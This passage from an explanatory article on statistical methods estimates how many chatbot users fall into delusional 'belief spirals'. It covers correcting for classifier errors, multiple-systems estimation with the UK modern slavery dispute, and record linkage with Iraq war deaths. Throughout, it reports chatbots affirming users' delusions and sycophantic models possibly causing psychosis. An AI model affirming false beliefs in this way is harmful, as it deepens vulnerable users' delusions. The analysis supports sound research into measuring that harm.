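The researchers had only a handful of examples of the signs that distortion had occurred. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many of them when they searched for those examples. This rules out a very high false-alarm rate, but a rate of 0.02% would produce just one false alarm in 5,000 conversations and could still account for two-fifths of the 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues consider the 0.048% a likely lower bound, since people can act on a false belief without telling Claude. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but it doesn't allow for false alarms, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

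Estimating how many people were affected also requires knowing how many severe conversations each of them had, which the study does not report. Suppose that 20,000 people have 100,000 conversations in a week and that 76 of these are severe. If 76 different people had one each, 0.38% of users were affected, but if two people had 38 each, only 0.01% were. The study rated every conversation in isolation, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. It could also miss a spiral spread over thirty short chats, each only mildly odd. OpenAI's follow-up describes the same difficulty with warning signs of self-harm and violence, which may look benign to someone who hasn't read the previous conversations.

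### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Researchers who know both can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

The derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* starts from the fact that flagged people are either true cases that the classifier caught or non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

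flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI has published neither number, so any correction of its figure is illustrative. The table starts from the 700 users per million whom the classifier flags and uses an assumed sensitivity of 80%.

| Assumed specificity | False alarms per million users | Real cases flagged per million | True rate | People, out of 800 million |
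|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 99.95% | 500 | 200 | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 600 | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 700 | 0.0875% | 700,000 |

The difference of 0.04 percentage points in specificity between the second and third rows triples the estimated number of people affected. Sensitivity matters less. At a specificity of 99.99%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 50% raises the estimated true rate from 0.075% to 0.12%. Pinterest's engineers also concluded that specificity matters more than sensitivity when violations are rare, and they write their instructions to the labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms.

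If the assumed specificity falls below 99.93%, the formula gives a negative number of people. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the formula often produces negative estimates. They also object that it treats sensitivity and specificity as known, when researchers have to estimate both from limited data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

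Researchers must also measure sensitivity and specificity in the same unit as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, sets out this requirement for sensitivity, but it matters for specificity too. For example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, and a company counts every user with at least one flagged message. Someone who sends 70 harmless messages a week then has about a 0.07% chance of being counted. A specificity of 99.999% for messages becomes 99.93% for these users, which would be enough to produce OpenAI's figure even if there were no real cases.

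OpenAI could narrow the range fairly cheaply by having clinicians read the conversations of 500 randomly chosen flagged users. They would find about 143 real cases if the second row of the table is right and about 429 if the third is. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among hundreds of millions of unflagged users, but Pinterest's method of sampling risky items more often would help.

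Donated logs can also be used to test sensitivity, since a classifier for delusional thinking should flag all 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations and reported that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. But these are long, extreme cases, and a classifier that flags all of them might still miss most people whose spirals lasted a few days.

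### From weekly to yearly counts

If 560,000 people are flagged every week, the weekly counts add up to 29.12 million over a year, with each person counted once for every week they are flagged. Dividing that total by the average number of weeks each person is flagged gives the number of different people. That number is 7.28 million if the average is four weeks and 1.12 million if it is 26.

A single week's data can't show how long people are flagged on average. Suppose half of the people flagged during a year are flagged for one week and half for 25 weeks. The average is 13 weeks, but in a typical week 25 out of every 26 flagged people are in the 25-week group. A researcher who followed up the people flagged that week would conclude that nearly everyone has a long episode.

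False alarms complicate the conversion further, because the classifier may wrongly flag different people each week. In the table's second row, the 560,000 people flagged include about 160,000 real cases and 400,000 false alarms. If each real case is flagged for 26 weeks and every false alarm involves a new person, the yearly total contains 320,000 real cases and 20.8 million people flagged by mistake. This is an extreme example, since the same novelists and role-players would probably trigger the classifier repeatedly. Even so, a yearly total can be much less accurate than the weekly counts behind it.

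A company that keeps its records long enough can avoid most of this by counting distinct accounts over the whole year. But Anthropic, for example, keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so its researchers had to rely on conversations that users had rated to look back over a year.

### Flagged distress and ordinary illness

OpenAI's 0.07% figure measures how users appear, regardless of how the chatbot replies. In one example conversation from its October post, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The chatbot replies that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. The user shows clear signs of psychosis and should count towards the 0.07%, but the exchange is not part of a belief spiral because the chatbot does not affirm the belief.

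Even some users whose chatbots affirmed their delusions would have become just as ill without a chatbot. OpenAI similarly says that symptoms of mental illness are present in every society, so some users of any sufficiently popular product will have them. If the 3% background rate of psychotic disorders quoted earlier held for ChatGPT's 800 million users, 24 million of them would have such a disorder, 43 times as many as OpenAI's classifier flagged.

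Given the 3% background rate, 560,000 flagged users would be unsurprising even if chatbots had never induced psychosis in anyone. The comparison doesn't show that chatbots protect people, because most people with a psychotic disorder are not in an emergency in any given week, many would not mention their symptoms to a chatbot, and the 3% may include people who recovered long ago. Platformer gives a different background rate, that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, which is far too broad to compare with signs of psychosis or mania.

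A useful background rate would be the share of people of the same ages and in the same countries who would show the same signs in a given week without a chatbot. Diagnosis rates don't provide this, because people can show signs without a diagnosis or have a diagnosis without showing signs. Mania needs its own rate because it comes in episodes, so the share of people who ever have it is a poor guide to how many have it in a given week.

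If the ordinary weekly rate of visible signs were 0.06%, the excess among ChatGPT users would be 0.01 percentage points, or 80,000 people. That is much smaller than the uncertainty from classifier errors, which changed the estimate by 0.05 percentage points between two plausible rows of the table. Researchers can solve this by applying the same classifier to both groups. If false alarms are equally common in each, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels them out.

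But people who don't use chatbots have no chat logs to classify. Researchers could compare heavy users with light users instead, but someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness. A better option is to compare similar users who receive different models. When a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic, it could give the update to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Ordinary illness would be about equally common in both halves, so a lasting difference in new cases would be good evidence that the older model was causing harm. This would measure the effect of one model compared with another, not the effect of chatbots as a whole.

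Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Without random assignment, the researchers could not determine whether the models had changed people's behaviour, different people had started rating their conversations, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

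## How overlap between lists yields a total

Two overlapping lists of belief-spiral cases are enough for a simple estimate of the total. A third list lets researchers drop one of that estimate's assumptions, but the result may then vary severalfold depending on the statistical model.

### Two lists

Imagine a country where, over one calendar year, a support group registers 400 people who had a belief spiral and clinics record 300. Researchers compare the two lists and find 24 people on both. All counts for this country are invented.

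Those 24 are 8% of the clinics' 300 patients. If the patients were as likely as anyone else in a spiral to join the register, the register holds about 8% of all cases. It has 400 people, and 400 is 8% of 5,000. In symbols, with n₁ people on the register, n₂ on the clinic list, m on both and N cases in total:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 24 = 5,000

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two lists contain 676 different people, so the estimate implies 4,324 cases on neither list. The idea is much older than its name. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces it to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661.

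Everything depends on the 24, which is a small number and partly a matter of luck. An overlap of 19 would have given 6,316 people and an overlap of 29 would have given 4,138. Five too few raises the total by more than five too many lowers it, so over many repetitions the formula comes out too high on average. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

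(401 × 301) / 25 − 1 = 4,827

The correction is small compared with the random error. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, use a closely related estimator whose standard error for these lists is about 975. Even if every assumption holds, two standard errors either side of 5,000 gives a range of roughly 3,000 to 7,000.

### The four assumptions

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, sets out the four classic assumptions for estimating a total from overlapping lists. Each assumption can fail when the lists are of people who experience belief spirals.

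| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail | Likely error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed population | Nobody becomes a case, or stops being one, between the lists | The register covers spring and the clinics cover autumn | Too high |
| Correct matching | Researchers link all records of the same person, and only those | A patient joins the register under a nickname | Too high |
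| Independent lists | Being on one list does not change the chance of being on the other | The support group urges its members to see a doctor | Too low |
| Equal detectability | Every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list | People with severe spirals are likelier to join the group and also likelier to see a doctor | Too low |

A missed match removes someone from the overlap of 24 and raises the estimated total, while a referral adds someone and lowers it. Researchers can also lower the total by merging two people who share a name, and the total can rise if people who have found a support group no longer feel they need a doctor.

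The overlap between two lists can't show whether the lists are linked. Independent lists would produce an overlap of 24 among 5,000 people, but strongly linked lists would produce the same overlap among a much larger number. The formula gives 5,000 in both cases.

### Closure when spirals start and end

People enter and leave belief spirals all the time, unlike the fish in a lake, which are mostly the same from one week to the next. Ms. A, for example, was free of delusions after seven days in hospital. A count of people currently in a spiral would therefore cover a population that changes while researchers are still compiling the lists.

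The usual remedy is to count everyone who was in a spiral at any time during a fixed period, such as a calendar year. Someone whose spiral ended in March still belongs to that population in October, and nobody can join or leave it once the year is over. Dividing the total by the country's adult population gives a 12-month prevalence.

Even with the population defined this way, the estimate can be wrong if the lists cover different parts of the year. Suppose that 5,000 people have a spiral during the year: 2,000 only in the first half, 2,000 only in the second half, and 1,000 in both. The register covers the first half and the clinic list covers the second, so 3,000 people are eligible for each. A register of 400 holds 13.3% of its 3,000, and a clinic list of 300 holds 10%. Only the 1,000 people with spirals in both halves can be on both lists, and about 13 of them will be. Even if both lists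 are compiled without mistakes, the formula gives 9,000 people, nearly twice the true number.

Researchers can align the lists by the date of each spiral rather than the date it was reported. Jim, whose crisis involved Grok, found the support group months after he had recovered. A register for the year of his spiral should include him, so researchers would have to wait perhaps six months for late arrivals, then keep only people whose spirals fell at least partly within that year. Clinic lists need the same delay because a patient may first mention a chatbot at a follow-up visit. A company would have to collect its flagged users over the whole year because a single week's list would contain mainly people with long spirals.

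Even then, a person whose spiral starts in late December has only a few days in which the company can flag it. Over a longer period, such cases make up a smaller share of the total, but more people will move abroad or delete their accounts before it ends.

The lists must cover the same area as well as the same period. The Human Line Project's 414 cases came from 31 countries, while Vanderbilt's 28 patients all came from one medical centre in Tennessee. If none of the 28 patients were among the 414 cases, the two-list formula would divide by zero. The reason might be that very few of the 414 live in Tennessee, in which case the lack of overlap would be no evidence about the number of unseen cases.

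### Adding a third list

Now suppose a chatbot company provides a list of 600 users in the same country whose conversations met the case definition during the same year. Researchers match all three lists and group people by which lists they appear on.

| Lists | People |
|---|---|
| Register, clinic and company | 6 |
| Register and clinic only | 18 |
| Register and company only | 30 |
| Clinic and company only | 24 |
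| Register alone | 346 |
| Clinic alone | 252 |
| Company alone | 540 |
| At least one list | 1,216 |

Each pair of lists gives a two-list estimate. The register and the clinics still give 5,000. The register and the company share 36 people, which gives 6,667, and the clinics and the company share 30, which gives 6,000. The three estimates are close enough to look reassuring.

The six people who appear on all three lists are harder to explain. If the lists are independent, the best single estimate of the total from all three together is 6,292 cases. The register then has 6.4% of all cases, the clinics 4.8% and the company 9.5%. Multiplying the total by these three shares gives an expected 1.8 people on all three lists. Chance would produce six or more only about once in a hundred times, although the chance of finding at least one count this unusual is higher when checking seven counts.

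The excess could mean that being on one list makes a person more likely to be on another, as when a clinic refers patients to the support group. It could also mean that a few people have spirals so dramatic that everyone notices them. In either case, 6,300 is probably too low.

### Log-linear models

Three lists divide the population into eight groups, or cells. Researchers can count seven of them, and the eighth contains everyone who is on no list. They fit a log-linear model to the seven counts and use it to predict the eighth. Statisticians have used these models to estimate war deaths, including in Peru, and the size of hidden populations of living people.

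The model expresses the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum:

log(expected count) = base + list terms + pair terms

Each list has a term that applies to everyone on it. A pair term applies to everyone on both lists of a pair and lets the lists overlap more or less than chance would predict. The sum for people on only the register and the clinic list contains the base, the register term, the clinic term and the register-clinic pair term. The sum for people on no list contains only the base, so once researchers have estimated the base from the seven observed counts, they can predict the eighth.

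Leaving out all the pair terms amounts to assuming that the lists are independent. The model then has four terms to fit seven counts, and it predicts 5,076 unseen cases, which is where the total of 6,292 comes from. With all three pair terms, it has seven terms for seven counts and fits them perfectly. The prediction for the eighth cell is then:

unseen = (6 × 346 × 252 × 540) / (18 × 30 × 24) = 21,798

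Adding the 1,216 people on the lists gives a total of 23,014, more than three and a half times the estimate from independent lists.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Of the 36 flagged users on the register, six have been to a clinic and 30 have not, so the odds are 1 to 5. Of the flagged users not on the register, 24 have been to a clinic and 540 have not, so the odds are 1 to 22.5. Flagged users on the register therefore have 4.5 times the odds of having been to a clinic. The model assumes the same ratio holds among people the company never flagged. Registered people in that group have odds of 18 to 346, or about 1 to 19.2, so under this assumption unregistered people have odds of 1 to 86.5. Since 252 unregistered people have been to a clinic, about 252 × 86.5 = 21,798 have not.

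No one can check the assumption that the ratio is the same in both groups, because calculating it for the people the company never flagged requires knowing the number of unseen cases. If the ratio in that group were 1 instead of 4.5, the same seven counts would imply 4,844 unseen cases and a total of 6,060. Statisticians call the assumption "no three-way interaction", and *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) also makes it. Adding another list doesn't remove the problem. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that a complete model always has one more unknown than there are observed counts. With three lists there are eight unknowns and seven counts, and with five there are 32 and 31.

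The estimate of 23,014 is also fragile. If a misspelled name had left only five people on all three lists and the other counts had stayed the same, the formula would have given 18,165 unseen cases, about 3,600 fewer.

### Choosing a model

Six other models include one or two of the three pair terms. Adding a term to a model never makes it fit the observed counts worse, so researchers need a rule for when a better fit justifies an extra term. Two common scores add a penalty for each term to a measure of how badly the model fits, and a lower score is better. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2 for each term. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 7.1 for 1,216 people.

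| Pair terms in the model | Estimated total | AIC above the lowest | BIC above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,292 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Register-clinic | 6,760 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Register-company | 6,025 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Clinic-company | 6,444 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Register-clinic and register-company | 6,886 | 3.8 | 12 |
| Register-clinic and clinic-company | 7,444 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Register-company and clinic-company | 6,060 | 5.3 | 14 |
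| All three | 23,014 | 0 | 14 |

A researcher who chooses by AIC will report 23,014 people, and one who chooses by BIC will report 6,292. The BIC result also depends on the definition of sample size. Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023), in *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*, point out that it could be the number of people or the number of observable counts, and that no strong argument of principle favours either. They use the number of people because it is standard in the field. If the sample size were instead seven, the number of observable counts, the penalty would fall to 1.9 per term and BIC would also select the model with all three pair terms.

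The estimated total also depends on how researchers search for a model. With many lists, they often can't compare every possible model, since five lists allow 6,893 of them. One shortcut, forward selection, starts with no pair terms and adds the most useful one at each step until the AIC stops improving. With the invented data, no single pair term improves the AIC, so forward selection stops immediately and gives a total of 6,292. Backward elimination starts with all three pair terms and removes them one at a time until the AIC stops improving. It also stops immediately, but gives a total of 23,014.

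In model averaging, researchers calculate a weight for each model from its score and report the weighted average of the totals instead of choosing one model. The usual AIC weights give an average of about 12,700 people, with 37% of the weight on the largest model. But that average falls in a gap between 7,444 and 23,014, where none of the eight models gives a total. BIC weights give about 6,300. Reporting both the low and high groups of estimates would be more informative than reporting either average.

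With ten times as many people in every cell, AIC and BIC would both clearly favour the model with all three pair terms. A larger sample would still not test the assumption about people the company never flagged, so the estimate would be precise but could be badly wrong.

### The estimate of modern slavery in Britain

No one appears to have published a multiple-systems estimate of belief spirals. The best-documented dispute over a similar problem is about modern slavery in Britain. Victims may be too ashamed or frightened to come forward, and some, like people who are still sure of what a chatbot has told them, don't regard themselves as victims.

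*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) used data on 2,744 potential victims whom various organisations had encountered in 2013. Bernard Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, grouped the sources into five lists: local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, the police together with the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, and the general public. Only 221 people, or 8%, were on more than one list.

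Silverman chose the model by forward selection with AIC, considering only pair terms. It included six of the ten possible pair terms and gave a total of about 11,300, with a 95% confidence interval that he rounded to 10,000 to 13,000. In this model, people known to a local authority had about 4.6 times the odds of being known to a charity, possibly because the two refer people to each other. People whom the public had reported were less likely to be on the charity, police or government lists, perhaps because those reports often lacked the details needed to match them to the other lists.

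He called the findings tentative, but the estimate contributed to the debates that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. In 2018 the government still described it as the most robust estimate available.

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, found that the result was less stable than it had seemed. He fitted all 1,024 models that allow pair terms among the five lists. Most gave totals near the original, but a separate cluster gave much larger ones, including the model with the best BIC. One form of model averaging produced two peaks and a median of 23,000. When he left out the list of reports from the public, the cluster of larger totals disappeared and the median fell to 11,400. Dutch data were even more sensitive. Under forward selection, merging the two smallest of six lists raised the estimate from about 60,000 victims to 146,000.

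Always assuming that the lists are independent would avoid this instability, but it can make the estimate much too low, as Silverman's example from the Kosovo war shows. Four lists contained 4,400 people who had been killed. The model that assumed independence gave a total of 7,400, while allowing for the strong links between the lists gave about 14,300.

### The case against the British figure

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that nobody should use the method for this purpose. They objected first that Silverman had used the same data to choose a model and to calculate its confidence interval, as if he had known the right model in advance. To test the effect, they generated 10,000 artificial data sets from a model with all ten pair terms, in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. When they fitted all ten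 pair terms to each data set, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number 94.4% of the time. With forward selection, it did so only 39.1% of the time, and the average estimate was 12,193. On the real data, keeping all ten pair terms gave almost the same total as Silverman's but an interval of about 6,200 to 20,800.

*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to a reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), Vincent and colleagues argued that the simulation should have left out the four pair terms that Silverman had found to be insignificant. Whitehead and colleagues counter that a sound procedure has to work whatever the truth is. That seems right, since nobody knows which pair terms are really zero, and a term can be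 insignificant merely because too few people are in the overlap.

Silverman and colleagues partly address this objection by drawing new samples from the observed cases and repeating the whole procedure on each, including the choice of model. They base the interval on how much the totals vary, and save time by considering only models that scored well on the original data, such as the best 50. The reply cites an interval of 9,300 to 14,300 for the British data from a method of this kind. In the one simulation it cites, such intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, well above 39.1% but below 95%.

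The second objection is that Silverman set all three-way terms to zero. Whitehead and colleagues started with a model containing every pair term and every three-way term, then used backward elimination. They estimated a total of 5,552, with an interval of about 4,400 to 7,500, which doesn't overlap with Silverman's. Their model has a better AIC than his but a worse BIC, so a researcher could defend either model.

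Whitehead and colleagues also simulated data from a model with three-way terms and only 648 unseen victims. Forward selection among pair terms gave an average estimate of 12,782, and none of its 10,000 confidence intervals contained the true value. This shows that the method can fail completely, but it is weak evidence that the British estimate is off by anywhere near that much. The 648 comes from a model with so many terms that they had to replace some zeros in the data with 0.1 to fit it, and the model's interval for the total ran from 2,751 to more than 64,000.

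Whitehead and colleagues complain that they have never seen an intuitive explanation of a three-way term, and ask how investigators can judge an assumption they don't understand. For three lists, the comparison of odds is a reasonable explanation. An expert on support groups could at least discuss whether registered people are 4.5 times as likely to see a doctor in one group as in the other. But five lists involve ten three-way terms, and probably no one has informed opinions about all of them.

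They suggest monitoring the number of known victims instead, with some allowance for changes in detection. For belief spirals, that would be a poor substitute because a single newspaper article can prompt reports from people whose spirals ended months earlier.

### Tests against known answers

Nobody knows the true number of slavery victims, so Binette and Steorts tested the method on smaller populations of known size. They treated the length of one list as unknown and estimated it from the other lists. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 people, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. A good method should come close to 94 using only the pattern of overlaps among those 40.

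Binette and Steorts built 11 such tests from British, Dutch and Australian data and tried four methods. On average, every method's totals were too low, by between about 16% and 40%, and individual estimates were typically wrong by a factor of roughly two. The best method's 95% intervals contained the true total 90% of the time. The independent model did no worse than the more elaborate ones. They call the results highly encouraging, but acknowledge that the test populations were small and included only people whom some organisation had already found. The tests therefore leave out people who avoid every organisation, who are the hardest to estimate.

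In the same test on the invented data, 36 of the company's 600 flagged users are on the register, 30 are on the clinic list and six are on both. The two-list formula therefore gives 36 × 30 / 6 = 180 people, when the true number is 600. It gives 144 for the register's 400 people and 120 for the clinics' 300. All three estimates are far too low, which suggests that the lists are not independent. However, the estimates all depend on the same six people on all three lists, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

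Binette and Steorts also tested how sensitive the British estimate is to small changes. One method adds a pair term only if it passes a test of statistical significance. With the threshold at 0.02, the interval was about 10,000 to 15,000. A very slightly stricter threshold widened it to about 10,000 to 30,000. Adding or removing a few cases had a similar effect. They concluded that the narrow interval was probably a fluke, and they recommend that researchers report results for a range of reasonable settings.

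British official bodies still disagree about the method. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating it, citing changes to the data sources and problems with the statistical model. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) calls it the most cost-efficient and least biased option for estimating all forms of slavery together. The Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman did his 2019 analysis, produced that review, so it is not wholly independent.

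As of that review, nobody had repeated the estimate for Britain. One practical obstacle is that when several organisations refer the same person, Home Office staff now merge the referrals into one record that doesn't preserve all the sources, so the information about overlap is lost. A national register of belief spirals could easily lose it in the same way. If a hospital and a support group both report a patient, the register should count that patient once but record both reports.

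## Matching people across lists and removing false cases

The two-list total of 5,000 assumes that researchers correctly found the 24 people who are on both the support group's register and the clinic list. In practice, their records would often lack real names. They would also have to remove people who never had a belief spiral, since false cases make a list longer and usually add nothing to the overlap.

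### Why one person can look like several

A clinic records its patients' legal names and dates of birth. A support group may have only a member's username, and a chatbot company may have only an email address. A mother who reports her son's spiral to a register may leave her own contact details, so the register has her name while the clinic has his. Some people also have several chatbot accounts.

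Journalists also pick out different details of the same case. MedPage Today (2025) describes Ms. A, the patient of Pierre and colleagues, as a medical professional, whereas López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a young woman who had worked on large language models. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* mentions a 26-year-old who went into hospital twice. These descriptions are compatible, but someone matching news stories by occupation would count two women.

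Researchers have to remove duplicates within each list before they compare lists. If 40 of the register's 400 entries are second reports about the same person, such as one from a brother after the mother has already written, the register holds 360 people. If 24 of them are also among the 300 people on the clinic list, the estimated total is 360 × 300 / 24 = 4,500. Leaving the duplicates in would raise the estimate by 500, to 5,000.

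### Scoring pairs of records

Record linkage means deciding which records on different lists refer to the same person. This is easy if the lists share a reliable ID number. Otherwise, researchers rely on details such as names and addresses, which people misspell, change or withhold. Even in census work, perfect linkage is "hardly ever met", according to *Two improvements of the method for population size estimation*.

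The standard approach comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. Researchers first put the fields into a common format, so that "3 May" and "05/03" don't count as different dates. They then compare every record on one list with every record on the other. The register and the clinic list produce 400 × 300 = 120,000 pairs, of which 24, or one in 5,000, are true matches.

For each field, researchers estimate how often it agrees when both records belong to one person, and how often it agrees by chance when they don't. If birth years agree in 96% of true matches and 3% of other pairs, agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 32. The Fellegi-Sunter score uses the logarithm of this factor, so researchers can add up the evidence from several fields. In base 2, a factor of 32 adds five points. The percentages below are invented.

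| Field | Agrees if same person | Agrees if different people | Points for agreement | Points for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 96% | 3% | 5.0 | −4.6 |
| Town | 96% | 1.5% | 6.0 | −4.6 |
| First name | 72% | 0.5% | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| Month the spiral began | 64% | 8% | 3.0 | −1.4 |

A different first name lowers a pair's match score by only 1.8 points because many people in support groups use nicknames. A different birth year lowers it much more, since few people get their own birth year wrong.

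Before the computer compares any fields, the odds that a random pair is a match are about 1 to 5,000. A pair needs 12.3 points to reach even odds, because 2 to the power of 12.3 is about 5,000. A pair that agrees on all four fields scores 21.2, which makes the odds about 470 to 1 in favour of a match. If only the month differs, the score is 16.8 and the odds are still 23 to 1. If only the first name differs, the score is 12.2 and the odds are about even.

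Researchers usually set two thresholds. With thresholds of 16 and 10, the computer would link pairs that score above 16 and reject those below 10, and a person would read both records for the pairs in between. This last step, called clerical review, would involve only about 11 pairs here, roughly five of them true matches. The reviewer can use details that the computer ignored. Two records of a woman who tried to reach her dead brother through a chatbot almost certainly describe the same woman, but two records of a man with a revolutionary theory of physics may well describe different men, because so many spirals involve such a theory.

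Adding up the points assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. That is doubtful for pseudonymous records, since someone who gives a support group a false name may also give a false town. The two disagreements would then be weaker evidence against a match than their combined points suggest. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, note that earlier corrections for linkage errors needed either this assumption or costly clerical review. They instead estimate the errors from the number of links each record has.

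### How linkage errors change the total

If researchers skip the clerical review and accept only pairs that score above 16, they will find about 16 of the 24 true matches and almost no false ones. The estimated total becomes 400 × 300 / 16 = 7,500, which is 50% higher than the correct figure of 5,000. If they instead find all 24 but also link six pairs of records that belong to different people, the overlap is 30 and the estimated total is 4,000.

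Linkage errors can change the estimated number of unseen cases by a larger percentage than the estimated total. *A General Framework for Multiple-Recapture Estimation that Incorporates Linkage Error Correction* (Zult, de Wolf and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with lists of 300 and 150 people, with 100 people on both. If linkage finds an overlap of only 90, the estimated total rises from 450 to 500 (about 11%), while the estimated number of unseen people rises from 100 to 140 (40%).

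Missed and false matches can also cancel out. Suppose the researchers relax their rule and accept every pair that differs only in first name. They gain about four true matches and about four false ones, which brings the overlap to around 24 and the total back to about 5,000. The total is right, although four of the links join strangers and four real matches are still missing. But the researchers wouldn't know this, and the linked records would mislead them if they studied what kind of person appears on both lists.

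To measure the errors, researchers can run a rematch study, in which people check a representative subset of the computer's decisions. Zult and colleagues use the results to correct the number of people in each combination of lists before fitting a log-linear model, so the correction works with any number of lists. In the invented data, a simple random check would be very unlikely to find the missed matches, because there are only four among nearly 120,000 rejected pairs, or one in 30,000. Reviewers would need to check more of the pairs just below the threshold and give each of them less weight in the calculation, much as Pinterest does when it samples risky images more often.

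Adding a third list can produce contradictory matches. A register entry may match a clinic record, and the clinic record may match a company account, while the entry and the account don't match each other. Zult and colleagues avoid this by linking two lists first and then linking the third to the combined result. How the lists are linked matters a great deal here because the largest three-list estimate depends heavily on only six people who appear on all three lists.

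### Two matches of the same Iraqi deaths

In October 2010, WikiLeaks published the US military's logs of violent incidents in Iraq. Iraq Body Count, a project that records civilian deaths from press reports and other public sources, had its own list for the same years. Two teams compared these sources and disagreed sharply about how much the lists overlapped.

Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, drew a systematic sample of the logs and scored each incident from 0 (no match in Iraq Body Count's list) to 3 (an almost certain match). Iraq Body Count's staff had already made their own comparison for *Iraq War Logs* (2010), checking every log with at least 20 civilian deaths and a random sample of 300 logs with fewer deaths.

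| Share of the logs matched to Iraq Body Count's list | Carpenter and colleagues | Iraq Body Count |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with one death | 17.4% | 28.5% |
| Incidents with 20 or more deaths | 94.1% | 98.3% |
| All incidents | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| All deaths | 46.3% | 81.2% |

(The 23.8% is itself slightly puzzling, because the 488 matches that Carpenter and colleagues report are only 20% of their 2,409 records.)

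Both teams matched almost all the large incidents. Part of their disagreement over deaths probably comes from combined entries. On one day, for example, Iraq Body Count had a single entry for 35 bodies found around Baghdad, while the logs listed each discovery separately, with the same total. Iraq Body Count's staff counted the deaths as matched but the incidents as unmatched. For incidents with one death, they matched 28.5% of the incidents but 73.5% of the deaths. Carpenter and colleagues scored whole incidents, so they may have left many deaths in combined entries unmatched.

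The staff's rules for matching incidents resemble scoring records field by field. They searched by date and place, then compared the number killed and the weapons used. If nothing fitted, they tried the day before, the day after and neighbouring provinces. They acknowledged that they could miss a true match if the two lists dated the incident more than a few days apart.

Iraq Body Count listed 91,055 civilian deaths for the months the logs cover. If its list contains 81.2% of the deaths in the logs, the two-list formula gives a total of about 112,000. If it contains 46.3% of them, the total is about 197,000. The difference of about 85,000 deaths is mostly due to different decisions about what counts as a match. Neither total is a sound estimate of the death toll, because large bombings were much more likely than single killings to reach both lists.

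Lists of belief spirals also contain combined entries, such as the OECD monitor's single item for "multiple reports". Someone on a hospital's list may well be among the people behind that item, but nobody can confirm it. Researchers should leave out any entry that doesn't describe a specific person. The two-list formula still works with a shorter list if the people on it are a fair sample of all cases, but it doesn't work if they can't be identified.

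### False cases

When two lists are nearly complete, the records without a match are the most suspect. Of the 239 logs with 20 or more civilian deaths, only six had no match in Iraq Body Count's list, and the project's staff set aside four of those. One was a mortar attack that injured 22 people and killed one, but the two numbers had been swapped. Another listed 20 deaths, but the accompanying text described eight to ten. The third reported a mass grave that nobody had confirmed. The fourth was a real helicopter crash, but it killed foreign security contractors, whom the project doesn't count.

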